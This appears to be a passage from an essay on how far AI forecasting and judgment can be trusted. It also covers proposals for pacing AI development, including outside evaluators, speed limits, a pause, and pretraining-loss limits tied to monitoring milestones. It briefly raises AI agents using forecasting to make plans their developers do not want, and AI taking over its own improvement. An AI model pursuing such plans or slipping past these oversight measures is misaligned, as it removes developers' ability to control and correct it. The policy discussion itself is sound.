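Even if the 1% forecast is correct, it doesn't show that the movement was wasting its money. Donors need to know how much their efforts raise the chance of a treaty and what a treaty would be worth. A small increase could justify a lot of spending if a treaty would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of Alexander's essay, so someone can now ask directly how much those efforts raise the chance, though nobody has shown that the answers are reliable.

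Gooen wants these systems but doubts that most people will quickly pay attention to them. Leaders' bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness, and somebody is usually already recommending the right choice. Overall strategy is also only a small part of what makes many organizations succeed. Gooen gives the example of a 20% better strategy, which might add only 0.5% to profit growth. Such a small effect is less reassuring for decisions about AI, where one bad choice could outweigh many good ones.

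Better forecasting helps AI agents as well as human decision makers. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can make better plans, including plans its developers don't want. An improvement in forecasting could therefore bring useful advice sooner and also make dangerous systems more capable.

### What each reading advises doing now

Someone who thinks AI judgment is keeping pace with other AI skills has good reason to start using it before it is perfect. A foundation could get AI forecasts for ordinary questions about its next 50 grants, such as whether a project will meet its first deadline, and a few months later compare their accuracy with that of its staff's forecasts. This would cost a few hundred dollars and give the foundation its own evidence about when to trust the system. If it waited for proof that AI beats everyone, it would miss the period when the help is cheap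 and the mistakes are still easy to catch.

If AI mainly speeds up checkable work, practicing with the tools isn't enough, because the gap between building and judgment grows in the meantime. The priority then is to slow building, speed up judgment, or both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks safety requires many years and doesn't expect the US lead over China to provide them. They disagree largely about how much time people need, which a forecasting leaderboard can't settle.

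Companies could also tie the pace of AI development to evidence that judgment has caught up. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common limits on their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They could add a milestone for advice, such as AI matching a panel of experts on conditional questions about AI policy. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the limit.

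Some decisions will come before anyone knows which reading is right. People should keep responsibility for those decisions and use AI for research and ordinary forecasts, where its record is strongest. They should also write down in advance what forecast would change their plan, and why. If Alexander's movement had done this before asking about the treaty, it would be easier to tell whether the movement rejected the 1% forecast for a good reason or because it was unwelcome.

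The Forecasting Research Institute expects to have better measurements of AI's conditional forecasting within a few months. A strong result on conditional forecasting should count for more than another tie on ordinary questions for someone deciding how much to rely on AI advice in 2027.
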